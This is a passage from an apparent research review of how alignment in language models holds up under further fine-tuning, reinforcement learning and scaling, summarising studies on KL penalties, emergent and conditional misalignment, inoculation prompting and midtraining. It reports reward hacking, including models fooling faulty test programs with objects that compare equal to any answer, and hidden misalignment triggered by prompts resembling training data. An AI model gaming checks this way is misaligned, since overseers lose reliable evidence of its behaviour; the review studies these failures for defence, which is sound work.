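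| Inoculation prompting | A description of the unwanted behaviour | About 40% of broad misalignment in a 7-billion-parameter model | Almost nothing | Bad behaviour remains without the prompt, or returns with a similar one |
| SAFE-DRIFT | Reference prompts and a large pool of task examples | Some drift on the reference prompts | A gradient for every candidate example, and sometimes a smaller task gain | Behaviour changes on the reference prompts or in situations they don't cover |

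## Testing whether the goal survives further training

Most of the experiments so far tested a model as soon as its training ended. A good result shows that the policy learned the intended goal, but it may not keep that goal, as with the simulated vehicles. Developers retrain models to add skills, and customers fine-tune them on data that nobody else has checked. An evaluator can try such changes on copies of the model. A sensible order is to remove the defence and continue the same training, then train on an unrelated task, and then train on data that conflicts with the goal. If a copy still looks aligned, the evaluator should also test it with prompts that resemble its training data.

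### Removing the penalty

In the one-number example, the policy moved away from its goal as soon as the anchor was gone. *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* provides evidence that a language model can do the same. The researchers used a model that gave bad medical advice but otherwise behaved well. This narrow behaviour corresponds to the intended goal, and training on the data without a penalty leads to broad misalignment.

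Producing the narrow model was difficult. After ordinary fine-tuning on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice, the model gave misaligned answers to about 40% of general questions and bad advice on about 60% of medical ones. Mixing in good advice on other subjects didn't separate the two behaviours. The model was still broadly misaligned when bad medical advice made up only a sixth of the data, and when the researchers diluted it enough to eliminate general misalignment, the model gave bad medical advice less than 5% of the time. With a KL penalty measured on other subjects, the model gave bad medical advice up to 65% of the time and no misaligned answers to general questions.

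When the researchers then dropped the penalty and continued training on the medical data, the model became broadly misaligned. This happened whether they trained only a steering vector (a list of numbers added to the model's activations) or a LoRA adapter (a small set of extra weights). Adding the penalty to a broadly misaligned model eventually made its misalignment narrow. As in the one-number example, the penalty determined where the model settled, regardless of where it started.

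#### Adding noise and scaling the weights

The same researchers compared the narrow and general solutions in two ways that need no further training. Let x be the change that fine-tuning made to the weights. To measure stability, they replaced x with

x′ = √(1 − ε²) · x + ε · y,

where y is noise at right angles to x. If y is as long as x, then so is x′. At ε = 0.6, for example, the model keeps 80% of the original change and gains noise 60% as long. The loss on the medical data rose faster for the narrow solution at every noise level and with every type of adapter.

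A solution is efficient if it achieves a low loss with a small change to the weights. To measure this, they multiplied x by different factors and recorded the training loss at each resulting length, or norm. The general solution typically needed a smaller change, and its loss was lower even when each solution was scaled to its best length.

Oddly, a model that misbehaves everywhere fits bad medical advice better than one that misbehaves only on medicine. One of the researchers suggested that the narrow model sometimes fails to recognise a medical question, and that these failures add heavily to the loss. Suppose the general model gives every target word a probability of 0.5, for a loss of 0.69, while the narrow model gives 0.6 to 95% of the words and 0.01 to the rest. The narrow model's average probability is higher, at 0.57, but so is its average loss, at 0.72. This explanation is tentative,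 since language models usually recognise medical questions easily.

Scaling the weights can also reveal misalignment that ordinary tests miss. With a weaker KL penalty, some models gave no misaligned answers at first but became broadly misaligned when the researchers scaled the fine-tuned weights. These models had learned the general solution, but the penalty had kept it too weak to affect their behaviour. Suppose misaligned answers appear once the weights have moved 1 unit in some direction, and the penalty limits the movement to 0.6. Tests of the finished model would find no misaligned answers, but doubling the change would move the weights 1.2 units, enough for those answers to appear.

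With a strong enough penalty, scaling no longer produced misalignment. Yet narrow models of this kind reverted after the penalty was removed, so passing the scaling test doesn't guarantee that a model will stay as it is. The reversion test is slower but more direct, though its result depends on what the continued training rewards. Here the medical data kept pushing toward general misalignment, whereas a model anchored during harmless training might have nothing to revert to.

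### Training on an unrelated task

In the maze experiments, an agent's first goal survived later training that didn't penalise it. Safety training in language models is often less durable and can weaken during fine-tuning on harmless data. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026) offers a geometric explanation.

Earlier work by Wei and colleagues found that removing a particular 3% of a model's weights made its safety training collapse, which suggests that safety depends on a small number of directions in weight space. If d of the n directions are sensitive, then on average a fraction d/n of a random update's squared length lies in them. With 1,000 sensitive directions out of a billion, that fraction is one millionth. An update for an unrelated task should therefore do almost no harm, which is the puzzle they start from.

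They answer that an update can start at right angles to the sensitive directions and then bend toward them. Suppose a model has two weights, u and v, which both start at 0. The task loss is −u + 0.1uv and the alignment loss is 50v², so only v matters for alignment. The slope of the task loss in the direction of v is 0.1u, which is 0 at the start, so training changes only u at first. As u grows, so does the slope, and training pushes v below 0. After a time t, u is about t and v is about −0.05t², so the alignment loss is about 0.125t⁴. Doubling the training time therefore multiplies the alignment loss by about 16, for example from 0.125 at t = 1 to 2 at t = 2.

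In general, early in training,

θ(t) − θ(0) ≈ −t · g + (t²/2) · Hg,

where g is the gradient of the task loss at the start and H is the matrix of its second derivatives, which describes how the gradient changes as the weights move. Even if g has no component in the sensitive directions, Hg may have one. Springer and colleagues call this curvature coupling. They prove that if alignment depends on a few sharply curved directions, the first gradient nearly avoids them, and the coupling is strong enough, then alignment loss grows at least as fast as the fourth power of training time. Such a loss is tiny at first and then rises steeply, which could explain why safety sometimes seems to fail suddenly.

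#### What the proof assumes

The proof treats the original model as perfectly aligned, so any movement in the sensitive directions makes it worse. A real model has faults, and some movements could correct them. The proof also covers only a short period at the start of training and assumes smooth, continuous updates. Springer and colleagues call the loss of alignment inevitable under their conditions, but they did not measure the coupling in a real model because that would take too much computation.

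The theory also does not include an anchor on alignment prompts. In the example, this anchor would add a penalty of (k/2)v², which pulls v back as soon as it moves. With k = 10, v reaches only about −0.02 at t = 2 instead of −0.2, and the alignment loss is about 0.02 instead of 2. Blocking all updates to v would also work here. In a real network, however, the sensitive directions rotate during training, so Springer and colleagues argue that a defence has to keep recomputing them.

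Their experiments partly support this. They fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B and LLaMA-3.2-3B on seven datasets, then had Gemini-2.5-Flash rate the models' answers to 520 harmful requests on a harmfulness scale from 1 to 5. Fine-tuning all the weights on 100 school mathematics problems raised the Qwen model's score from 1.24 to 3.42, but raised the LLaMA model's only from 1.11 to 1.38. Training a LoRA adapter on the same problems left the LLaMA model's score at 1.10, so training on an unrelated task does not always weaken safety.

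They also calculated how far each finished update extended into the sensitive directions. This overlap score mostly separated datasets that did little harm from those that did a lot when training adjusted all the weights, but not when it used LoRA adapters. A high score also doesn't identify the cause, since a task that pushed in the sensitive directions from the start would produce one too.

*When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) provides some evidence that the geometry changes during training. Its measurements indicate that safety depends on fewer directions than general ability does. After harmless fine-tuning, the last layers were more sensitive than before to changes that affect safety, but most middle layers were not. Accuracy on science questions fell by only about 10%, while refusal of harmful requests fell much more.

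#### Safety basins

A refusal test after fine-tuning shows whether a model is still safe, but not how close it is to becoming unsafe. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, measure this with an idea from Peng and colleagues, the safety basin. Let S(θ) be the attack success rate, the percentage of harmful requests that get a harmful answer from a model with weights θ. Moving the weights a distance α in a direction d gives

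f(α) = S(θ + αd).

The basin is the connected region around the aligned weights where S stays below some threshold. Its edges are sharp, so the weights can change somewhat with little effect, but a small further change can then remove most of the model's safety. VISAGE is the average safety margin, 100 − S, over weight changes in random directions, of which this study used 100. A higher value means a wider basin.

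Bach and colleagues fine-tuned two models on 3,000 ordinary instructions and answers, chosen in different ways from a set of 15,000.

| Training examples | Qwen-2.5-7B: VISAGE | Qwen-2.5-7B: attack success | LLaMA-3.1-8B: VISAGE | LLaMA-3.1-8B: attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.5 | 2.1% | 67.7 | 3.2% |
| Moderate gradients | 65.5 | 5.8% | 59.3 | 4.9% |
| Random | 57.0 | 12.7% | 52.8 | 9.8% |
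| Largest gradients | 48.8 | 18.4% | 48.9 | 15.1% |

An example has a large gradient when the model's own answer would be very different from the target. Many large-gradient examples came from tasks with very short answers, where the aligned model would have written more. Training on them brought the model's outputs closer to those of the pretrained model, which had no safety training, so leaving them out is an easy precaution. Choosing the examples with the smallest gradients protected safety even better, but lowered average task performance by 0.8 to 1.9 points in later tests.

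Measuring the basin only along random directions can be misleading. *AsFT* (2025) reports that the basin is much wider along the direction in which safety training moved the weights than along a harmful direction nearly perpendicular to it. By the same d/n calculation as before, a random change will almost never move the weights far along one particular harmful direction. An evaluator should therefore also measure the basin along directions from real fine-tuning runs.

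The total distance a model has moved is also a poor measure of misalignment. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) compared training on dangerous advice about extreme sports with training on harmless answers to the same questions. Models trained on the dangerous advice gave misaligned answers 7.4% to 26.4% of the time, depending on the model, while those trained on the harmless answers did so at most 0.46% of the time. Yet in two of the four models, harmless training moved the internal measurements 72% and 65% as far as dangerous training did. The study's monitor used the direction of movement along seven alignment-related traits. In its main tests, it missed 1.8% of misaligned checkpoints, while a monitor that used random directions missed 43.9%.

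### How quickly alignment reverses and returns

Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, describe the change in alignment during supervised fine-tuning as the sum of two forces. A driving force comes from the training data, and a rebound force comes from the model's existing habits. In the simplest version of their model, the change in alignment at one point in an answer is proportional to

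s(1 − s) · [(1 − s) · C₋ − s · C₊ + D].

Here s is the probability that the answer will turn out aligned. C₊ is the sum of the squared probabilities of the model's next-word choices in aligned answers, which measures how concentrated those choices are. C₋ is the same for misaligned answers. D is the driving force, which is positive if the training data resembles the model's aligned answers more than its misaligned ones.

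Suppose s is 0.9, C₋ is 0.1 and the training data is unrelated to safety, so that D is about 0. If aligned answers almost always begin with the same word, C₊ might be 0.8, and the bracket is −0.71. If they begin in ten equally likely ways, C₊ is 0.1 and the bracket is −0.08. The model that almost always begins with the same word would lose alignment about nine times as fast. If the training data came from the model itself, D would cancel the rebound exactly.

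Huang and colleagues tested these predictions on base models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, training them first to answer harmful requests safely and then on unsafe answers. Safety declined quickly, however long the safety training had lasted. Models trained to be misaligned recovered just as readily when trained on benign data. Models trained on fixed refusal templates lost safety faster than models trained on varied refusals, even when the later training used only ordinary instructions.

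Experiments on these reversals need careful controls. When *An Emergent Mirage* matched the lengths of good and bad answers, models could still go through repeated cycles of misalignment and realignment, but they no longer recovered almost immediately.

Huang and colleagues also found that the longer a model was first trained on a behaviour, the faster it relearned that behaviour after it had been reversed. They retrained models on safety data after their safety had returned to its original level, and found the same pattern for misalignment. A model that looks repaired may therefore need only a few steps of bad training to become misaligned again. An evaluator can test for this by comparing how many updates it takes to produce the bad behaviour in the repaired model and in one that never had it.

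The two forces are too complex to measure directly in a large model, so the experiments support the theory only by confirming its predictions. The theory also assumes that the effect of one example on another stays roughly constant during training, which is plausible for short supervised runs but less so for long reinforcement learning runs.

### Conflicting data and more reinforcement learning

A harder test uses further training that pushes the model away from its earlier behaviour. Much of the recent evidence concerns alignment midtraining, in which developers continue pretraining on documents about how AI systems should behave, before the model learns to follow instructions. Developers hope these documents will influence what the model learns from all its later training.

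#### OpenAI's midtraining experiment

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, tested this on a model about the size of o4-mini. One copy trained on 230,000 documents (about 340 million tokens) describing AIs that choose aligned actions. Another trained on similar documents in which the AIs choose misaligned actions, and a third skipped this stage. All three then went through supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and reasoning questions, with no safety training.

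On multiple-choice questions close to the documents, the copy trained on aligned documents did best and the copy trained on misaligned documents did worst, as expected. The difference mostly disappeared in conversation, where both midtrained copies did at least as well as the one that was not midtrained. On one test of concern for human wellbeing, the copy trained on misaligned documents did best. In agentic tests, which included impossible programming tasks and opportunities to break rules secretly, the average scores of the three copies did not differ significantly.

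Reinforcement learning affected behaviour more than the documents did. Alignment improved as this training continued on all but one of the conversation tests. The researchers suggest that any documents about alignment, good or bad, may make the subject more prominent and help the model learn good behaviour later. They tried only one kind of document, so the effects of other kinds might last longer.

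#### A charter against profit

*Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) introduced a direct conflict between following a charter and minimizing cost. The models acted as clerks in a fictional port, assigning trading voyages to crews. A clerk could choose crews by the charter's rules about qualifications and fair turns, or choose the cheapest crew. The researchers midtrained GLM-4.5-Air, a model with about 110 billion parameters, on 190 million tokens about clerks who follow the charter. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 assignments in which the crew required by the charter was also the cheapest.

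When the two later disagreed, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. That rate fell to 13% when the researchers replaced 164 of the 8,192 examples (2%) with ones that favoured the cheapest crew. The reverse experiment gave a similar but weaker result. A model midtrained to maximise profit did so 92% of the time after training on ambiguous examples, and 46% of the time when 2% of the examples favoured the charter.

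The ambiguous examples give no reason to prefer either motive, so they correspond to a flat loss in the one-number example. The 164 conflicting examples add a slope. This also fits OpenAI's beneficial-trait experiment, where replacing 5% of the training data had a large effect. In both cases, a small share of the data could determine behaviour that the rest did not.

After the conflicting examples, the model still knew the charter and endorsed it about as often as before, so the damage didn't show in conversation. Its decisions also became more sensitive to cost, with the model following the charter less often as the charter's choice became more expensive. An evaluator who only asked about the model's values, or who only tested cases where following the charter cost little, could have missed the change.

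Baines and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning, using a 26-billion-parameter Gemma model and ambiguous tasks. Midtraining on the charter raised charter-following by 34 percentage points when measured after supervised fine-tuning, but by only 8 after reinforcement learning without written reasoning. The model kept its knowledge of the charter, but that knowledge no longer determined its decisions. When it did reason in writing, it often considered the charter, sometimes quoting it, and then chose the cheapest crew anyway.

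Midtraining did help with rules that the later examples left out. In another test, the fine-tuning examples demonstrated five of the charter's seven clauses. GLM-4.5-Air followed the other two 53% of the time after midtraining on the charter, compared with 19% after midtraining on unrelated text. For a smaller model, the rates were 37% and 26%. The gain shrank when the midtraining documents described those two clauses without showing anyone following them. Most of these results come from a single training run per condition in an artificial setting.

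#### The beneficial-trait model under pressure

Jagadeesh and colleagues tested whether reinforcement learning on beneficial traits made a model harder to corrupt. They first placed instructions to act as a bad medical adviser before the questions in five health and mental-health tests. The standard model's average score fell from 0.395 to 0.144, while the beneficial-trait model's fell from 0.455 to 0.336. Instructions to give careful advice raised both models' scores by about 0.09, so the beneficial-trait model hadn't simply become less responsive to instructions.

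They then fine-tuned models to give inaccurate or unsafe medical advice. The table shows how much each score fell, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Test | Model before reinforcement learning | Beneficial-trait model |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| HealthBench Professional | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| General misalignment | 0.36 | 0.08 |
| Questions about alignment | 0.46 | 0.07 |
| Compliance with OpenAI's behaviour rules | 0.27 | 0.16 |

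The beneficial-trait model still learned to give bad medical advice, but much less of the damage spread to other subjects. The comparison model had received none of this reinforcement learning, so standard training with the same amount of compute might have given similar protection. The test with harmful instructions is better evidence that the beneficial traits themselves help, because both models in that test had received equal training.

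#### Comparing the experiments

In both the charter and the medical experiments, later training largely overrode earlier alignment in the behaviour it targeted. In OpenAI's midtraining experiment, the effect of the documents faded even though the later training wasn't designed to oppose them. Both midtraining studies found that a model's answers to questions could show an effect that was weak or absent in its actions.

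Differences between the settings could explain why the beneficial traits seemed more durable. Midtraining taught the models through documents, before they had learned to act as assistants, whereas Jagadeesh and colleagues rewarded the model's own behaviour late in training. Their attack was also supervised fine-tuning on one subject, and they measured its effects on other subjects. They did not test whether beneficial traits survive a long run of reinforcement learning that rewards the opposite behaviour.

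Other midtraining studies have had better results. Baines and colleagues cite work by Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic, in which training on documents about Claude's constitution improved behaviour in new agentic tests. Some of the effect survived later reinforcement learning. Both the documents and the later training differed from those in OpenAI's study, so the findings don't directly contradict each other. The safest approach for an evaluator is to repeat the tests at intervals during the actual post-training run.

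### Prompts that resemble the training data

A model can pass all these tests on general questions and still misbehave when a prompt resembles its earlier training. *Conditional misalignment* describes this problem after data mixing, later training on good examples, and inoculation prompting, even though all three often eliminated misalignment in standard tests.

To test data mixing, the researchers trained GPT-4o on insecure code combined with helpful conversations. Even when 90% of the mixture was insecure code, the model gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of general questions. When they asked the same questions but told the model to write its answer as a Python string, which resembled the code data, the rate rose to 25.0%. It was 22.3% even for a model trained on only 20% insecure code. The misalignment in these answers was broad and extended beyond insecure code. In another experiment,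 a fifth of the training recipes were poisonous fish dishes and the rest were safe. The model answered normally when a user was bored on a road trip, but gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time when the user was bored on a fishing trip.

Training on good examples afterwards worked better. A GPT-4o model trained on insecure code and then on 10,000 helpful conversations gave misaligned answers only 0.41% of the time when given the Python instruction, though this was still about ten times its rate without the instruction.

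#### Inoculation prompting

To test inoculation prompting, the researchers trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant". The model behaved well without that instruction, but became misaligned again under harmless instructions such as "You are a direct, honest assistant". These harmless instructions did not cause misalignment in the original model or in one trained with secure code.

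Some triggers had the opposite meaning to the training prompt. In one experiment, the data contained 90 answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, all in a distinctive format, among 3,000 ordinary examples. Without inoculation, models asked for their name in that format claimed to be Hitler 31% of the time. The researchers also trained models with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Most of these models almost never made the claim without an instruction, but nearly always made it when given the training instruction. Telling them never to adopt unexpected characters also often triggered the claim. The results varied widely between training runs, and a different inoculation prompt produced far fewer triggers.

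The researchers suggest that training changes both a model's general tendencies and its tendencies in contexts like the training data. The defences correct the general tendencies but can leave the context-specific ones in place. In Kaczér and colleagues' comparison, selected interleaving is also a form of data mixing, so it could have left misalignment that general questions didn't reveal. *Conditional misalignment* did not test KL penalties for this problem.

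Anthropic has used inoculation prompting in reinforcement learning, where the model writes its own attempts and usually reasons before answering. Both features seem to help. Researchers trained GPT-4.1 to give false answers to trivia questions, using either its own inoculated answers or another model's. Under the exact training prompt, it was misaligned in 11.6% of answers after training on its own answers and 21.6% after training on the other model's. Prompts similar or opposite to the training prompt had no effect on the version trained on its own answers. In a related experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1, including written reasoning in the training data lowered the misalignment rate from 6.3% to 3.1%. Both experiments used supervised training, and the researchers left full reinforcement learning to future work.

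#### Choosing which prompts to test

An evaluator can't try every possible trigger, but Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) offer a way to narrow the search in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*. They used each model's internal activations before fine-tuning to measure how far 822 test prompts were from the average training prompt. After the models were fine-tuned on harmful data, the prompts closest to the training data generally produced the most harmful answers. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the average rank correlation between distance and harmfulness was −0.73, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship.

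The form of the training data mattered as well as its content. When Li and colleagues rewrote advice as code, or code as advice, without changing its meaning, misalignment on the standard questions changed substantially. Advice had the stronger effect, probably because the questions also take the form of advice. Test questions should therefore match the training tasks in format, including any templates and tools, as well as in subject.

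Li and colleagues' results also suggest that one internal direction may not reveal all misalignment, so a monitor built from one kind of bad data may fail on another. *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* found that models trained on different harmful datasets converged on the same representation of general misalignment. Li and colleagues confirmed this for datasets that gave advice. In one model, the directions for medical and financial advice had a cosine similarity of 0.77, where 1 means the same direction. But the similarity between medical advice and insecure code was −0.04, which means the two directions were nearly unrelated. Removing the insecure-code direction from the medical model made it more misaligned.

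Distance is only a rough guide for choosing prompts. It did not predict how misalignment changed when Li and colleagues paraphrased a prompt or added random tokens to it, so an evaluator needs to try several wordings of each prompt.

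## How the defences fare as models grow

Most of the experiments described so far used models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, because researchers can afford to train many copies of them. A developer who wants to apply the results to a much larger model needs to know whether larger models exploit the same reward more, whether the same penalty constrains them equally well, whether mixed training still works, and whether good behaviour is harder to keep after training. These questions are separate because a larger model might exploit a reward less often than a small one but still lose its safety training faster.

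### Exploiting the same reward

Gao and colleagues, who measured the overoptimization curve, trained policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters against the same proxy reward model, without a KL penalty. The true reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both policies, with almost the same gap between proxy and true reward, although the researchers had thought the larger policy might overoptimize much faster. The larger policy performed better overall and gained less from training. The results were similar whether the proxy reward model had 12 million parameters or 3 billion.

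Mahmoud and colleagues found a comparable pattern at larger sizes when they repeated their medical run, in which GPT-4o-mini checked answers against a rubric, using Qwen2.5 policies of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and a KL penalty of b = 0.01. At the first checkpoint, the three stronger models rejected about 39% of the criteria that GPT-4o-mini judged each policy to have newly satisfied. That share rose by about 25 percentage points at every size. The stronger models did rate the larger policies' answers as better. The 32-billion-parameter policy also performed best at its last checkpoint, step 400, whereas the two smaller ones had peaked by step 250. A larger policy may therefore keep improving for longer even while a growing share of its new credit is undeserved.

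A better checker made far more difference than a larger policy. When GPT-OSS-120B checked the 7-billion-parameter policy's answers, the stronger models rejected only 15% to 21% of the newly satisfied criteria, and that share did not grow during training.

#### Where exploitation falls with size

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, trained Qwen3-VL models, which accept images as well as text, to answer harmless questions about pictures and refuse risky ones. The simplest reward scored only the form of the answer and strongly favoured refusal. A second also checked for keywords from a reference answer. A third added a keyword check for visual evidence and a penalty for invented details. A much larger model, with 235 billion parameters, judged the trained policies. The table shows how often it classified outputs on clear-cut questions as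 reward hacking.

| Reward used in training | 2 billion | 4 billion | 8 billion | 32 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Form of the answer only | 42.6% | 33.2% | 19.1% | 18.3% |
| With answer keywords | 25.5% | 16.6% | 14.5% | 11.9% |
| With answer and visual-evidence keywords | 27.7% | 20.0% | 17.2% | 14.1% |

Larger models exploited every version of the reward less. Under the simplest reward, the 32-billion-parameter model still gave a worse answer than its supervised starting point 54.9% of the time. Adding answer keywords to the reward cut this to 26.4%, the best result for any combination of reward and size. Ambiguous questions were harder at every size. With answer keywords in the reward, they raised the 32-billion-parameter model's hacking rate from 11.9% to 15.8%.

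The effect of size also depended on the training algorithm. In a stress test, one exact refusal phrase earned 5 points and every other response lost 1. For models of 2 to 8 billion parameters, the hacking rate stayed between 48% and 53% with GRPO and between 67% and 68% with RLOO, which compares each answer with the average of the others. With DAPO, a variant of GRPO, it fell from 67.2% to 45.5% as the models grew. A trend across sizes may therefore disappear when a developer switches algorithms.

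#### Where exploitation rises with size

Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, found the opposite trend in programming. They trained Qwen2.5-Coder models on contest problems with a faulty test program that a model could exploit in three ways, such as returning an object that compares as equal to any expected answer. After training with the same budget, models with 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters exploited the tests in 8%, 48% and 65% of attempts, respectively.

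The researchers also asked each model about a fixed set of cheating solutions. They counted how often the model clearly assessed whether a solution was correct, predicted whether the tests would accept it, and explained how the solution could fool them. By the end of training, the three models did all three in 10%, 62% and 78% of cases.

Beigi and colleagues call this a threshold-like pattern, but three model sizes are too few to tell a threshold from a steady rise. The smallest model might also have learned to cheat in a longer run, since even the 14-billion-parameter model didn't cheat regularly until about step 164.

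#### Why the trends differ

These results can all be true, because the outcome depends on how fast a model's ability to cheat grows compared with its ability to do the task. Suppose honest and cheating answers both earn a reward of 1 if they pass. As in the earlier software-test example, the share of passing answers that cheat is then the same in the optimal policy under a KL penalty as in the reference policy. The table gives three invented cases.

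| Case | Smaller model: honest and cheating passes | Share that cheat | Larger model: honest and cheating passes | Share that cheat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheating is easy | 20% and 20% | 50% | 60% and 15% | 20% |
| Cheating takes skill | 10% and 0.1% | 1% | 30% and 10% | 25% |
| Both abilities grow equally | 20% and 5% | 20% | 40% and 10% | 20% |

The image experiment resembles the first case, because even a small model can refuse every question. Fooling a test program takes some knowledge of programming, as in the second case. The rubric experiment looks more like the third, perhaps because writing something good takes much the same skills as writing something a weak checker accepts. This explanation is plausible, but the studies did not test it directly.

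The studies also measured exploitation differently. Yao and colleagues counted exploits among all outputs, while Mahmoud and colleagues counted them only among criteria that a policy had newly satisfied since the previous checkpoint. A larger policy could exploit the reward less overall than a smaller one, even if exploits made up the same share of its newly satisfied criteria. Gao and colleagues compared average rewards, which a rare exploit would barely change.

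None of these four studies varied an anchoring penalty at more than one policy size, so they provide evidence about the pressure on a defence at each size, but not about how well the defence withstands it.

### Carrying a penalty coefficient to a larger model

Tuning a penalty on a large model takes a lot of compute, so a developer would like to find the penalty's coefficient, b, on a small model and reuse it on the large one. Çağatan and Akgün provide some evidence that this may work. A KL penalty with b = 0.05 kept training stable for Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, all trained at the same learning rate. The largest stayed particularly close to its reference policy.

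Çağatan and Akgün's runs with an entropy bonus suggest that a KL divergence that is safe for one model size may not be safe for another. At a low learning rate, the smallest and largest models moved steadily away from their starting points without collapsing immediately, but the intermediate 2.8-billion-parameter model overoptimized severely at similar divergences. Çağatan and Akgün conclude that each model has its own KL budget, though the 2.8-billion-parameter model's result could also be due to chance.

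Gao and colleagues' two policies, by contrast, had nearly the same budget, but they shared a reward model, and changing the reward model changes the budget considerably. In the formula for the overoptimization curve, A stayed roughly constant across reward model sizes, while B was smaller for larger reward models. With A = 1, lowering B from 0.4 to 0.3 moves the curve's peak from a KL divergence of about 20 nats to about 106. A developer who enlarges the reward model along with the policy may therefore be able to allow much more divergence, and a KL target copied from the small run could stop the large one too early.

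A coefficient can also fail to transfer because the larger model is more likely to try an exploit before training. In the earlier example with three possible responses, the exploit had a reference probability of 1%, and training with b = 2 raised it to 8%. Suppose a larger model uses the exploit 5% of the time before training, and the unhelpful response is less likely by the same amount. Training with b = 2 would raise the exploit's probability to 30%, and keeping it at 8% would require b to be about 9.

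#### Separately tuned penalties

Ackermann and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 chat models with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters and searched for the best penalty strength, b, at each size. They tried values between 0.03 and 0.15 for the two smaller models, and 0.05 and 0.1 for the largest. They also trained the two smaller models on school mathematics, using b = 0.05 for both without tuning it. The table shows win rates for chat and true accuracy for mathematics.

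| Task and scorer | Model size | No penalty | KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat, learned reward model | 0.5 billion | 12.8% | 16.9% |
| Chat, learned reward model | 1.5 billion | 21.7% | 27.6% |
| Chat, learned reward model | 3 billion | 44.2% | 52.8% |
| Mathematics, small model judges answers | 0.5 billion | 20.7% | 24.2% |
| Mathematics, small model judges answers | 1.5 billion | 1.9% | 55.5% |
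| Mathematics, program checks answers | 0.5 billion | 52.1% | 44.2% |
| Mathematics, program checks answers | 1.5 billion | 72.9% | 72.4% |

In chat, the tuned penalty helped at every size, and its benefit grew from 4.1 to 8.6 percentage points. But the researchers built each reward model from the same fine-tuned model as the policy it scored, so the reward model grew along with the policy. The reward model for the largest policy was also trained on only half as many comparisons as the others. Ackermann and colleagues report the best b only for the 1.5-billion-parameter model, where it was 0.1, so these runs don't show how to adjust b to a model's size.

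The mathematics runs show more clearly why it is risky to copy a coefficient from one model size to another, because b was the same at both sizes. When the policy could fool the judge, the penalty raised the smaller model's accuracy by 3.5 points and the larger one's by 53.6. When a program checked the answers, the penalty lowered the smaller model's accuracy by 7.9 points and the larger one's by only 0.5. A developer who tested only the smaller model might have dropped the penalty, and the larger model's accuracy would then have collapsed. The smaller model's results are averages over three runs, but the larger model had only one run per setting.

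In the summarisation experiments, resetting the reference policy at intervals helped the smaller model more in both the Pythia and Qwen2.5 families. Resets raised the win rate by 15.9 points for a Pythia model with 1 billion parameters and by 7.9 points for one with 2.8 billion. For Qwen2.5, they raised it by 16.1 points at 0.5 billion parameters and lowered it by 0.5 points at 1.5 billion. The larger Qwen model already won 82.5% of comparisons without resets, so it had less room to improve.

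The strength of the gradient penalty didn't transfer reliably either. Ackermann and colleagues had to tune it for chat. The value they list for the 3-billion-parameter model, 0.003, is a tenth of the best value for the model half its size.

A coefficient from a small model is therefore a reasonable starting point for a search on the larger one, but the larger model needs its own test. Signals measured during the large run may transfer better than fixed settings. Mahmoud and colleagues' stopping signal, the self-internalization gap, peaked at the same checkpoint as the reward from the stronger models for the policies with 7 and 14 billion parameters. For the largest policy, it peaked 75 steps before that reward did, when the reward was already close to its maximum.

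### Mixed training at different sizes

Research on replay, which mixes old training data into new training, gives some idea of how much old data a larger model needs. In *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection*, Bethune, Grangier and colleagues (2025) continued training models of several sizes on text from specialised subjects, mixing in different shares of the original pretraining data. Mixing in 1% stopped the models from forgetting the pretraining text.

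The largest of these models had just over a billion parameters, and the study measured how well they predicted ordinary text. It did not test whether replay preserves honesty or other aligned behaviour, and it did not use a reward that pushes against such behaviour. In the earlier calculation with interleaved data, a 1% share would improve alignment only if the alignment gradient were about 50 times the length of a task gradient at 120 degrees to it. The small share in the replay study is therefore encouraging for tasks that barely conflict with the old behaviour, but a developer can't assume it is enough when the reward favours an exploit.

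In the charter experiment by Baines and colleagues, some clauses were missing from the later examples. Training on alignment documents improved compliance with those clauses by 34 points in the larger model and 11 points in the smaller one. This fits the idea that larger models generalise more from the same documents. But the experiment included only two models, and both were trained on the documents before the task training rather than alongside it.

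#### A flawed second reward

The image experiment is better evidence on adding a second reward, because Yao and colleagues added the same one to models of four sizes. Their third reward, meant to encourage answers based on what was in the picture, raised the hacking rate by 2.2 to 3.4 points at every size, compared with rewarding answer keywords alone. A policy could satisfy the keyword check by naming objects without using the picture to answer, and the models with 32 billion parameters were about as susceptible to this as those with 2 billion.

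In a separate task about charts, a vision-language model checked the visual evidence instead, and adding that check lowered the hacking rate from 10.0% to 8.5%. Because the tasks also differed, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the checker's quality. Still, the keyword-check results are a reason not to expect a larger policy to make up for a flawed second reward.

#### Inoculation prompting

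Kaczér and colleagues tested inoculation prompting in supervised fine-tuning on models of two sizes. It prevented emergent misalignment effectively in a model with 32 billion parameters but removed only about 40% of it in one with 7 billion. One possible explanation is that a larger model more readily links the bad examples to the instruction to produce them, so training on them changes its default behaviour less.

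The researchers also report that inoculation prompting hinders learning of the narrow bad behaviour. The 7-billion-parameter model learned that behaviour almost as well with the prompt as without it, so the effect probably appeared mainly in the larger model. If the developer wants the model to learn the narrow behaviour, a defence that barely affects learning in the smaller model could noticeably hinder it in the larger one.

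### Keeping alignment after training

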